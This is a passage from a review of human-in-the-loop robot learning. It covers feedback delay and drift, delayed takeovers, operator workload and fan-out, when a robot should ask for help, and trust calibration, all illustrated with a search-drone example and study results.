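Zhang and colleagues used a simpler correction in GUIDE. They shifted all ratings earlier by a fixed amount, two seconds in bowling and one second in the mazes. They chose these delays after trying the games themselves, and argued that it was reasonable to assume a constant delay when people rate continuously.

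A later experiment on takeovers gives some reason to doubt that. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, had two operators watch 100 videos of a robot failing at a task and mark when they would step in. Each operator watched every video five times. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, between viewings of the same video. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A fixed shift can't correct for a delay that varies like this. These operators watched recordings without interruption, and the delay would probably vary more for someone who keeps looking away to check images.

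### Raters change their standard

Feedback drift is harder to correct than delay because it can't be timed. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for it in the ratings from the 50 GUIDE participants. They used an image-recognition network to arrange short clips of play on a map, with similar clips close together, and coloured each clip by its rating. In the two maze games, neighbouring clips mostly differed in colour, which meant that people had rated similar play inconsistently. The pattern was less clear in bowling. Ji and Chen also picked out pairs of nearly identical clips at least 100 time steps apart and found very different ratings. They suggest that people reward exploration early on but later penalise it because they expect the software to head for the goal.

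The inconsistency in the maps could reflect a moving standard, but inattention or a badly chosen delay would scatter the colours in the same way. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper on COACH, provides stronger evidence for a moving standard. Online participants trained a virtual dog that behaved badly, passably or well in its first two episodes. In the last episode, they tended to rate passable behaviour positively if the dog had behaved badly before, and negatively otherwise.

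Some apparently inconsistent ratings may reflect real preferences. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that scored similarly on the task's own reward. Simulated raters don't do this, because their ratings depend only on that score. The people may have been careless, or they may have cared about something the score left out.

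### Turning ratings into comparisons

Drift causes the most error when software compares ratings from different times. Suppose a drone's operator slightly prefers low passes to high ones, by 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second minute, they see a high pass and rate it 0.2. By the eighth minute, they expect more of the drone and rate everything 0.4 lower. They then see a low pass and rate it 0.1, though they would have given it 0.5 earlier. A network fitted to the raw ratings will wrongly score high passes above low ones.

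Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, avoids this by comparing only ratings given close together, since a slow change in the operator's standard shifts both by about the same amount. The software takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. In each pair, it treats the higher-rated clip as the preferred one. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records no preference, so that a twitch of the mouse does not count as a judgement. It then fits a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. The trained players performed worse when either the five-second window or the 5% margin was removed.

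The 45 comparisons still come from only ten numbers, so some are redundant. If the first clip beats the second and the second beats the third, comparing the first and third adds nothing. The method also does not directly compare distant moments. For example, an operator who flies low over the river and high over the ridge ten minutes later gives no feedback on which they preferred.

Ji and Chen collected no new ratings. They started from where the GUIDE participants had stopped rating, after five minutes of bowling or ten minutes in a maze, and used the new reward models to continue training for another 15 or 50 minutes. They reported separate results for the 15 participants with the best scores on cognitive tests, whom the GUIDE team had already found to be better trainers.

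Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE's stand-in in all three games with the ratings from those 15, but fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure hunt with the ratings from all 50. Comparing neighbouring ratings removes a slow drift, but it can't correct ratings from someone who was confused or not paying attention.

Ji and Chen added a voting version. They first trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 raters. Each model then scored pairs of clips from everyone's sessions, and these scores served as its votes on which clip was better. The software averaged the votes into a label between 0 and 1, where a value near 0.5 meant that the models' votes conflicted or that they scored the two clips about the same. It then trained a final reward model on these labels. This version did best in all three games, both with the top 15 raters and with all 50. In both mazes, it did better than a detailed reward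 that experts had written by hand, pooling everyone's ratings, or using a plain majority vote.

Voting works here because all 50 people wanted the same thing, so their disagreements were mostly noise. When operators have different preferences, such as how much risk to accept, a vote could at most supply the drone's prior.

Both versions produce a stand-in for a person who has left, and stand-ins have a weakness that better training on the same ratings doesn't fix. The stand-in in GUIDE assumes that a person's rating depends only on the situation and the action, and it keeps applying the standard of those ten minutes for as long as it runs. If the operator would accept more risk as the light fades, but rated the drone only at noon, the stand-in has no data to predict the change. And as the drone improves, more of its behaviour will be unlike anything the operator rated. Still, some substitute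 is hard to avoid. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) argues that people are unlikely to keep watching until a machine has finished learning, and in its experiments earlier methods learned less well once the feedback stopped.

### When the takeover comes late

Takeovers require no rating scale or spare hand, but they also lag behind the operator's reason for intervening, and the delay can be much longer than a reaction time. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path. If the person takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path, even though leaving the path was the mistake.

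Operators may step in late because they are distracted or because the error is too small to notice until it has built up. They may also have learned to trust a machine that often recovers from its own mistakes, so they wait to see whether it will recover again. Because of this trust, delays may grow as the machine improves.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three handling tasks. People took over after the robot had stopped making progress or gone backwards for a while, although its latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times.

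A common way to learn from takeovers is to penalise whatever the machine did immediately beforehand. If the operator takes over late, this misses the original fault. Penalising a longer stretch covers the fault but also a lot of good driving.

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), is meant to find the fault within the longer stretch. They assume that a person has a rough sense of how bad each action is, adds this up over the last few seconds, and steps in when the total passes a threshold. The threshold is lower for an attentive person than for a distracted one.

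1. After a takeover, or at the end of the session, the person says how late it was on a four-point scale. A 1 means that the car had made a minor mistake, a 2 that it would soon have crashed or had slowed down badly, a 3 that it was about to crash, and a 4 that the takeover came too late to help.
2. The software compares stretches of driving that ended in a takeover with stretches that did not. It assumes that the first kind was worse overall, but only if the person's threshold was at least as high as in the second.
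3. A network learns a cost for each action, so that the totals agree with these comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. Actions that are also common in untroubled driving end up with little of the blame.
4. The software trains the driving policy to copy what the person did after taking over and to avoid costly actions everywhere else.

The condition in the second step matters when the operator is busy, because a busy operator's failure to intervene is only weak evidence of good driving. A stretch that a distracted operator let pass may have been worse than one that an attentive operator stopped, so the software does not compare the two.

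To keep the costs realistic, the researchers also trained the network on altered versions of the expert's actions, assigning higher costs to larger alterations. Without this step, the method failed almost completely on the highway.

In tests of LfDI, human experts supervised a simulated car. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Training method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
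| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| Copy the expert's corrections | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Copy the expert and add preference queries | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| Penalise the moments before a takeover | 100% | 30% | 44% |

On the highway, the LfDI car also travelled nearly twice as far as the next-best method's car. It completed the roundabout in 72% of runs, compared with 65% for the runner-up. At the intersection, all the methods completed about half of their runs.

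Some of the highway gain came from extra driving without supervision, in which the software labelled crashes automatically. Without that data, the car still crashed in only 50% of runs. Replacing the person's answers about lateness with a rough preset value raised the crash rate from 34% to 58%.

The highway result also used over 2,200 takeovers, more than one operator is likely to make in an afternoon. The overseer of the river drone made 144 in five simulated flights. The delays on the highway were partly deliberate. The researchers gave the experts a target for how late to step in and raised it as the car improved, though they report that many delays happened anyway. A separate test with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert isolated the effect of delay. With equal amounts of data, ordinary copying earned a reward of 4,165 when trained on prompt takeovers and 3,343 when trained on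 late ones.

Even if a machine correctly identifies which actions led to interventions, it can fail at its task if it learns only to avoid them. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated lander whose supervisor stopped it whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A method that only minimised interventions taught it to stay away from the ground. They address this by keeping the new policy close to the original one, which at least tried to land. A drone whose operator keeps pulling it up would need a similar constraint, or it may stop searching under the trees.

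### Tired and busy operators

People generally don't keep up the same pace of feedback for ten minutes, although the budget at the start assumed that the operator would. Guangliang Li and colleagues had 498 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam press keys to train software to play a version of Super Mario, for up to 15 minutes. The amount of feedback rose at first and then dropped sharply. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several other studies in which people gave less feedback over time, and less of it was positive.

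Operators may give less feedback over time because they are tired. The COACH paper offers another explanation, that people stop commenting once the machine does what they expect. The system should treat silence as mild approval if the operator is satisfied, but ignore it if the operator is tired.

Fatigue can also make feedback less reliable without reducing the amount. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement between the annotators fell in the same late batches where the longest runs became common. Labelling text differs greatly from supervising a drone, but GUIDE's mouse window is vulnerable to the same problem, because an operator who rests a hand on the mouse while thinking about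 something else will presumably keep producing two ratings a second.

Designers can get people to give more feedback, but this doesn't always improve the results. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train software to play Tetris. One version was programmed to play worse when the student's feedback dropped. This seemed to draw more feedback from the students who trained it successfully, but across all the students the software ended up playing worse than a version that always played as well as it could. In a study of 51 people, Li, Whiteson and colleagues found that displaying the software's performance or its uncertainty made people train it longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display led to better results.

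There is less evidence on what happens when the person has a second task. The closest test is Mathewson and Pilarski's experiment, in which 13 participants controlled one of a simulated robot's arms through muscle signals from their right forearm. In one condition, they also rated it by pressing keys with their left hand. Feedback looked sparser when they did both, and some said it was difficult to concentrate on both. However, neither the difference in the total number of ratings nor the effect on how well they controlled the arm was statistically significant.

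The timing of the gaps in the ratings is more worrying than their number. Ratings dropped off whenever the robot's arm changed position, because the participants were busy responding to it. If the drone's operator likewise stopped rating whenever something happened, the software would get many ratings of uneventful cruising but very few of a low pass over a possible sighting.

That task was also designed to be undemanding. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) describes a harder setup in which people supervise a robot that fetches groceries from shelves while they track a moving target on a screen. Repeating GUIDE with such a tracking task would be a much better test of how much feedback an operator can give. Until someone does, designers should plan for a small fraction of the ideal amount. If the search leaves the operator one minute in ten to answer comparisons, the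 17 bits shrink to 1.7, about enough to choose among three options.

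## When should the machine ask, and what does asking cost the operator?

If an operator has time to answer only a few questions during a search, the timing of each one matters. A question about altitude barely disrupts the operator while the drone is flying out to the valley, but if it comes while they are zooming in on a patch of orange, they may lose their place or miss the hiker. To weigh these disruptions, designers need a way to measure workload, the mental and physical demand a task places on a person.

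### Measuring workload

The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task after finishing it. They rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers combine the ratings into a score, usually from 0 to 100. As Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, the questionnaire is necessarily retrospective, so a machine can't use it to decide when to ask. It also gives only one score for a whole session, so a quiet hour with five frantic minutes may get the same score as an hour that was moderately busy throughout.

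Spoken ratings during the task give better timing, but each one interrupts the operator again. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe a trial in which an experimenter asked the commander of a robot swarm for ratings about every ten minutes. On one difficult shift, only one planned rating fell in a period of high workload, and the experimenter missed it because of a distraction.

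Another approach is to give people a second task and see how well they do it. If supervising a robot takes most of their attention, they should do worse on the second task. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), 20 people guided a simulated rescue robot five times. For 30 seconds of each run, they also had to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes were identical. For half of the participants, both the person and the software could switch between manual and autonomous driving. This group averaged 6.6 correct answers when they did the shape task alone before the runs, and 8.5 while also supervising the robot on the fifth run. The improvement is more likely due to practice than to supervising the robot, and a study that always tests its new interface last could mistake practice for a lower workload. The second task also adds to the workload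 it is supposed to measure.

A machine can track an operator's workload through physiological signals, without asking questions. Adams and colleagues fitted their commanders with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and added a microphone and a noise meter. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using the latest 30 seconds of data. But these signals also respond to stress. On a day when important visitors were watching, the software estimated a high physical workload for a commander who was not moving enough to explain it. The software also used a fixed average for visual workload instead of measuring it, because an eye tracker would not fit with the commander's virtual-reality headset.

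Workload also depends on what the person was doing just before. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones, in which one drone vanished. After each clip, they reported the missing drone's colour and rated their workload. When a clip had two fewer drones than the one before, people tended to rate it at least as demanding as when the number had stayed the same. This modest effect disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. If something similar happens over longer periods, an operator who has just reduced a backlog of images may need a short pause before the next question.

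### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Questions also take time that the operator could spend on other vehicles. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that term for the number of robots one person can operate at once. The usual estimate is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* defines neglect time as how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the robot's performance back up.

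Suppose each drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to attend to three others, so the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. If preference questions add 10 seconds per drone per cycle, the interaction time rises to 30 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3, so the operator can manage one fewer drone.

The answers could make up for this if they reduce how often the operator has to correct each drone. If the neglect time rose to 90 seconds, the operator could again handle four drones while answering questions. Once the questions stopped, the estimate would rise to 90/20 + 1 = 5.5, or five whole drones. But if the drones still need attention every 60 seconds, the questions are worth asking only if they improve the search.

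In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots people can handle. They argue that neglect time confuses how long the robot can manage alone with how long the operator thinks it can. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds but its operator checks on it after 40, the fan-out in the example drops from four to three. The robot's ability sets only an upper limit. Hunt and colleagues add that the limit varies so widely with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that no single number is practical.

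Field trials have since put one person in charge of far more vehicles. Adams and colleagues studied the final exercise of a swarm programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days, the commander had between 81 and 93 real drones and ground robots, plus at least 30 simulated ones. Over 12 shifts, about 3% of the 12,181 estimates of the commander's workload were above the overload threshold. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

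This was possible because the commanders did not steer the vehicles one by one. Adams told Oregon State University that they selected a "play" and made minor adjustments to it, as a quarterback would. For example, a commander could order a survey of a building, and the software would choose suitable vehicles and plan their routes. In terms of the formula, the operator attended to a few groups, each of which could be left alone for some time.

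Overload came mostly when the commander was writing new instructions or dealing with faults, and it was also only weakly related to the number of vehicles. The longest spell of overload came while network failures kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground. One commander felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

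The trial is good evidence that one person can run such a swarm, but weaker evidence about how hard most operators would find it, because it had only two commanders and both had helped develop the system. They rated their workload at 33 on average, well below the 47 estimated from the sensors.

Nobody asked these commanders about their preferences, but the trial suggests that a question such as how low to fly should cover a whole play, so that the operator answers once for thirty drones.

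### A rule for asking

Whether the machine should ask depends on a comparison:

ask if (expected gain from help × chance that the help is useful) > cost of the interruption

The gain from asking is the improvement over what the machine would achieve on its own. Suppose a drone keeps circling in front of a rock face, and good directions would let it search three more hectares in the next ten minutes than it would alone. If there is a 50% chance that the operator's directions will be good, the expected gain is 1.5 hectares. The drone should therefore ask if looking away from the images costs the operator the equivalent of one hectare, but not if the operator is examining a possible sighting and the interruption costs the equivalent of five.

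The benefit of asking about a preference accumulates over everything the machine does afterwards. In the earlier route example, the drone loses one point each time it flies the route its operator likes less. If it doesn't know whether the operator is hasty or cautious, it will choose wrongly half the time and lose an average of 0.5 points per flight. One answer about those routes identifies the right type 73% of the time, reducing the expected loss to 0.27 points. The question is therefore worth 0.23 points per flight. If answering burdens the operator as much as losing one point, the drone should ask when it has five or more such flights left, but not when it has four. This favours asking early, preferably before take-off, when an interruption is least disruptive.

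A question should be able to change the machine's decision, not just reduce its uncertainty. In the first example, the drone chose between two routes based on the operator's weight *w*, and the choice changed at about *w* = 2.7. If the drone is already sure that *w* is between 4 and 6, a more precise estimate would not change its choice.

### Learning when to ask for help

Many robots alert their operator when they cross a simple threshold, such as being stationary for too long. The threshold doesn't account for whether the robot would soon free itself or whether the operator could help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, instead trained an alert policy on logs of past missions.

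The logs covered 134 episodes in which a simulated robot explored tunnels and a person could help by placing a waypoint on its map. The policy takes in the robot's recent movements and progress, the time since the last alert, and a map of nearby obstacles. At each step, it either lets the robot continue or sends an alert.

The same neural network also learns to make two predictions. The first, robot autonomy, is how much progress the robot will make if left alone. The network learns this from periods without human help. The second, human helpfulness, is how much progress is likely to follow an intervention. The network learns this from the area explored after past interventions. Learning to make these predictions helps the network extract the information it needs to decide whether to send an alert, although the predictions do not trigger alerts directly.

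The reward function for the alert policy works as follows:

- The robot earns 1 point for a step in which it explores new ground and loses 1 point otherwise.
- An alert that leads to useful help earns between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much ground the robot gains. If the help achieves nothing, the alert loses 1 point.
- If nobody responds, the alert earns 1 point if the robot stays stuck and loses 1 point if it gets going by itself.

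This accounts for the gain from help and the chance that it will be useful, but barely for how much an interruption disrupts the operator. An unnecessary alert loses one point whether the operator is idle or overwhelmed, and the policy has no information about the operator's other work.

In simulations with software in place of the operators, the robot explored 232 square metres with simulated experts and 217 with simulated novices when it used the learned policy. With threshold alerts, it explored 199 and 190. A simpler alternative to the learned policy, which sent an alert whenever predicted autonomy was low and predicted helpfulness was high enough, resulted in 219 and 205. The researchers also replayed 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so it was not simply freeing itself after each alert.

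Twenty people then supervised a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored an outdoor area. Throughout, they also checked the robot's images and accepted or rejected the objects it had detected, much like the operator in the search example. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. Threshold alerts were sent if Spot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

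| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

People received fewer interruptions, explored 14% more ground and reported a lower workload with learned alerts than with threshold alerts. The differences in trust and recovery time were not statistically significant.

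People reported the highest workload in the session with no alerts. There they had to keep checking whether the robot was stuck, and several said it was hard to divide their attention between the robot and the images. An alert interrupts the operator, but a reliable alert system also lets them stop checking. Simple threshold alerts brought nearly two thirds of the total reduction in workload, though only a quarter of the gain in area. A designer who mainly wants to relieve the operator could therefore start with thresholds, which are much easier to build and test.

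The participants were mostly novices, and experienced operators may already know when a robot needs help. The researchers did not report how accurately people checked the images, so the study can't show how much each alert hurt performance on that task. All of the alerts were requests for navigation help. A stuck robot gives the operator an obvious reason to respond, while a question about preferences is easier to put off and harder to answer.

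### Making preference questions easier

Preference questions are hard to answer partly because the two options can differ in several ways at once. In the MIT study *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tried to make these questions easier to answer and more informative. They noted that people who demonstrate a task attend to some aspects of it and neglect others. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but give little thought to how close it gets to a laptop. Active query selection normally starts from what the demonstrations implied, so the first few questions go towards correcting false conclusions about the laptop.

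Merker and colleagues replaced this starting point with an informed prior. This prior keeps what the robot learned about the well-demonstrated features, assumes nothing about the neglected ones, and gives irrelevant features a weight close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the software selects questions about them. Before the questions, the researchers also gave a short explanation in which they named the feature the robot was unsure about and asked the person to focus on it.

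Twelve people tried a simulated arm carrying coffee under all four combinations of prior (old or informed) and explanations (with or without). They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The informed prior and the explanations both improved the learned reward, especially together. Explanations also reduced NASA-TLX workload and made the questions easier to answer, while the informed prior had no effect on workload. Under the rule for asking, both increased the gain from a question, and explanations also lowered its cost.

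These were favourable conditions. Participants had no other task, and the experimenters told them what the arm was supposed to do, so they were not expressing preferences of their own. The software also had perfect information about which features the demonstrations had neglected.

Merker and colleagues then compared the workload of answering explained questions with that of correcting a robot by physically moving its arm, which 12 people had done in an earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for the questions, at 3.8 against 31.7. With physical demand excluded, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is discouraging for the drone's operator, whose work is nearly all mental.

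The explanations would also need to change for a preference like *w*, which is a trade-off. If an operator looks only at the crash risk of two routes, they will pick the safer one whatever their *w*, so the drone learns nothing about how many hectares they would give up for that safety. Merker and colleagues saw a related problem in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, explained questions helped at first, but the learned reward got worse with more answers because none of them showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant in the user study was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. The drone may do better to explain the trade-off: "I don't know how much extra risk you would accept to search faster."

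### Learning before the task or during it

A machine that has learned from earlier missions has less to ask about during the next one. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation* (February 2026), Singh, Sanchez and colleagues tested whether it should also keep learning during the task. Participants used a NASA simulation with four simultaneous jobs: keeping a crosshair on a moving target, watching gauges and warning lights, managing fuel tanks and responding to radio calls. Software could take over one job at a time.

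The researchers compared three versions of the software. One followed a fixed rule, stepping in when the participant's estimated workload was too high. Another had learned in advance which job to automate in which situation, using recordings of nine earlier participants. The third started the same as the second but kept learning from the current participant during the session. Nineteen people each did one 52.5-minute session with the fixed rule and another with one of the two learned versions.

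| | Fixed rule | Learned in advance | Tuned during the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, rated during the session (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Workload, rated during the session (1–5) | 2.71 | 2.38 | 2.99 |
| Smoothness of teamwork, rated during the session (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.40 | 3.06 |
| NASA-TLX after the session | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Failure rate, gauges and lights | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
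| Failure rate, radio calls | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |

People rated the version that had learned in advance above the live-tuned one on all three questions asked during the session, and reported a lower workload with it afterwards. But on the longer questionnaires after the session, the live-tuned version mostly scored higher for reliability and teamwork. It also did better on radio calls, while the fixed rule did best at managing fuel. Different people used the two learned versions, with only about ten in each group, so some of these differences may be due to who was in which group. The most consistent result is that live tuning came with a higher workload.

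Singh and colleagues suggest that people had to monitor and interpret more complicated behaviour, and that changes during the task may have disrupted its timing. This is plausible, but their questionnaires don't clearly support it. People who used the live-tuned version were slightly less likely to say it was hard to tell what the software would do next.

Live adaptation can also be expected to burden the operator it is meant to help in other ways. Each update makes some of what the operator knows about the machine out of date. An operator who is unsure how a drone will now behave will probably check on it sooner, which lowers the fan-out even if the drone is flying better. Updates may also come at bad times. A drone that learns from takeovers will change most when things are going wrong, using feedback from an operator who has no time to think. One session also provides little data, so the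 drone may adapt to something that happened only once. The operator is adapting too, and may be getting used to behaviour that the next update will remove.

A machine can still respond to its operator without learning during the task. The version that had learned in advance used a fixed rule to decide which job to automate, based on each participant's heart rate and breathing, among other things. A drone could learn before the search that its operator accepts more risk as the light fades, then fly lower at dusk without updating anything. If the operator's takeovers suggest a different rule, the drone can propose it when it lands for a new battery, and the operator can accept or reject the change before the next flight.

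The study's results also hint at how the drone could tell when its operator is too busy for a question. When Singh and colleagues compared possible inputs using recorded data, information about the state of the tasks was by far the most useful, and a policy that had only workload estimates scored no better than random choices. The number of images waiting to be checked may therefore be a better guide for the drone than the operator's heart rate, and using it doesn't require the operator to wear a chest strap.

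## Does adapting to the operator lead to well-placed trust?

In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, people gave their highest trust ratings to the software that had learned in advance when to help. Higher trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. An operator who trusts a drone too little wastes time checking on it, and one who trusts it too much misses its mistakes. Experiments have shown that adapting a machine to its operator's preferences can increase the operator's trust, but they have not yet shown that the operator then trusts the machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

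### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the drone to fly itself. Trust and reliance often occur together, but an operator who trusts the drone's route planner may still fly by hand because setting up the planner takes too long. Another may distrust the planner but use it because 200 images are waiting. Reliability is how often the machine does the job correctly, and it doesn't depend on what the operator thinks or does.

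Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a machine and how reliable it is. Lee and See apply the term to trust itself, the attitude behind that reliance. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. As an example of overtrust, they cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation failed and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. In an example of undertrust, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

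An operator's trust can also be right on average but wrong for particular functions or situations. Lee and See call trust "specific" when it matches the capability of each function and changes with the situation. A drone may hold its altitude reliably but often mistake tarpaulin for a jacket, and its camera may work much worse at dusk. An operator who trusts all of the drone's functions equally will check its altitude too often and its images too rarely.

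### A model of how trust changes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally. Each success adds to one count and each failure to another, and the predicted trust is the first count's share of the total:

trust = success count / (success count + failure count)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. The starting counts represent the person's initial attitude, and the amounts added differ between people. Suppose an operator starts with counts of 2 and 2, and adds 1 for each success and 2 for each failure. Trust begins at 2/4 = 0.50. A success raises it to 3/5 = 0.60, then a failure lowers it to 3/7 = 0.43, below where it started.

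Earlier studies found that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and that trust settles with experience. The model reproduces both findings. With both counts at 20, for example, a failure would lower trust only from 0.50 to 0.48.

It also implies that trust can settle at the wrong level. If the machine succeeds a fraction *r* of the time, trust approaches

*r* × success weight / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

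If a drone succeeds 80% of the time, the trust of the operator in the example ends up at 0.67, however long they work together. With the opposite weights, 2 for a success and 1 for a failure, trust ends up at 0.89. It ends up at 0.80 only if the operator weighs successes and failures equally. We can't say the first operator's trust is too low without knowing what they mean by 0.67, because a trust rating may not be an estimate of how often the drone will succeed.

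Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people. Each had steered four simulated drones while checking their images for threats, helped by a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given the first ten ratings and then one in every ten, the model predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The model fitted badly for some people whose trust kept swinging up and down, and for four who reported almost no trust throughout.

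The model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, which poorly suits a machine that learns. If a drone fails ten times in its first week, the operator in the example needs 20 successes before their trust returns to 0.50, even if the drone has since fixed the fault. A later version, *TIP* (2023), adds second-hand trust, so that one operator's trust also changes when another reports theirs. At a change of shift, the new operator's trust could therefore depend on how the drone performed last week, even if it has changed since.

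The model also needs a definition of success. That is easy for a threat detector, since there either was a threat or there wasn't. When a machine recommends trading safety for speed, success depends on whose preferences we use to judge the result.

### Learning the operator's preferences and adopting them

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of recommendation on 54 University of Michigan students. In a simulated town, each participant guided a soldier through 40 sites, some of which held gunmen. A drone scanned each site and reported the chance of a threat. Software recommended whether to send an armoured robot in first, and the participant could ignore the advice. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who met a gunman without it lost five points of health.

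The software scored each outcome with a weighted sum of health lost and time lost. The two weights added up to 1, so it had only one number to learn about each person, much like the drone's *w*. The researchers compared three versions:

- The non-learner assumed that the person's weights were the same as its own.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights from their choices. It used them to predict their trust and whether they would follow its advice, but still chose its recommendations by its own weights.
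- The adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and adopted them.

Each participant completed one mission with each version. They rated their trust after every site. After every mission, they filled in questionnaires on trust, willingness to rely on the software, and workload. The researchers measured team performance by the health and time remaining, weighted by the participant's stated preference between the two before the mission.

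In the first experiment, 30 people used software with a good prior, which was based on data from earlier participants and leaned towards saving health. In the second, 24 people used software that started with every possible weight equally likely.

| | Good prior: non-learner | Good prior: non-adaptive | Good prior: adaptive | No good prior: non-learner | No good prior: non-adaptive | No good prior: adaptive |
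| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
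| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With a good prior, adaptation had no measurable benefit. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. The researchers suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable.

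Without a good prior, the adaptive learner clearly did better on every measure except team performance. People who worked with it were also less frustrated and felt that they had performed better. People trusted the non-adaptive learner no more than the non-learner, so learning what people want gains little trust if the machine doesn't act on it.

A good default seems to have worked at least as well as adaptation. Trust ended at 0.81 for the non-learner with a good prior and 0.64 for the adaptive learner with an uninformed prior. These were different people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests collecting data from earlier operators before building a drone that adapts to each new one. The fixed versions in the second experiment were also probably easy to beat. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report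 on 12 people, describes setting the fixed weights from the same uninformed prior, which amounts to valuing health and time equally, although most people care more about health.

Team performance scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points in the second experiment. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain of five or six points.

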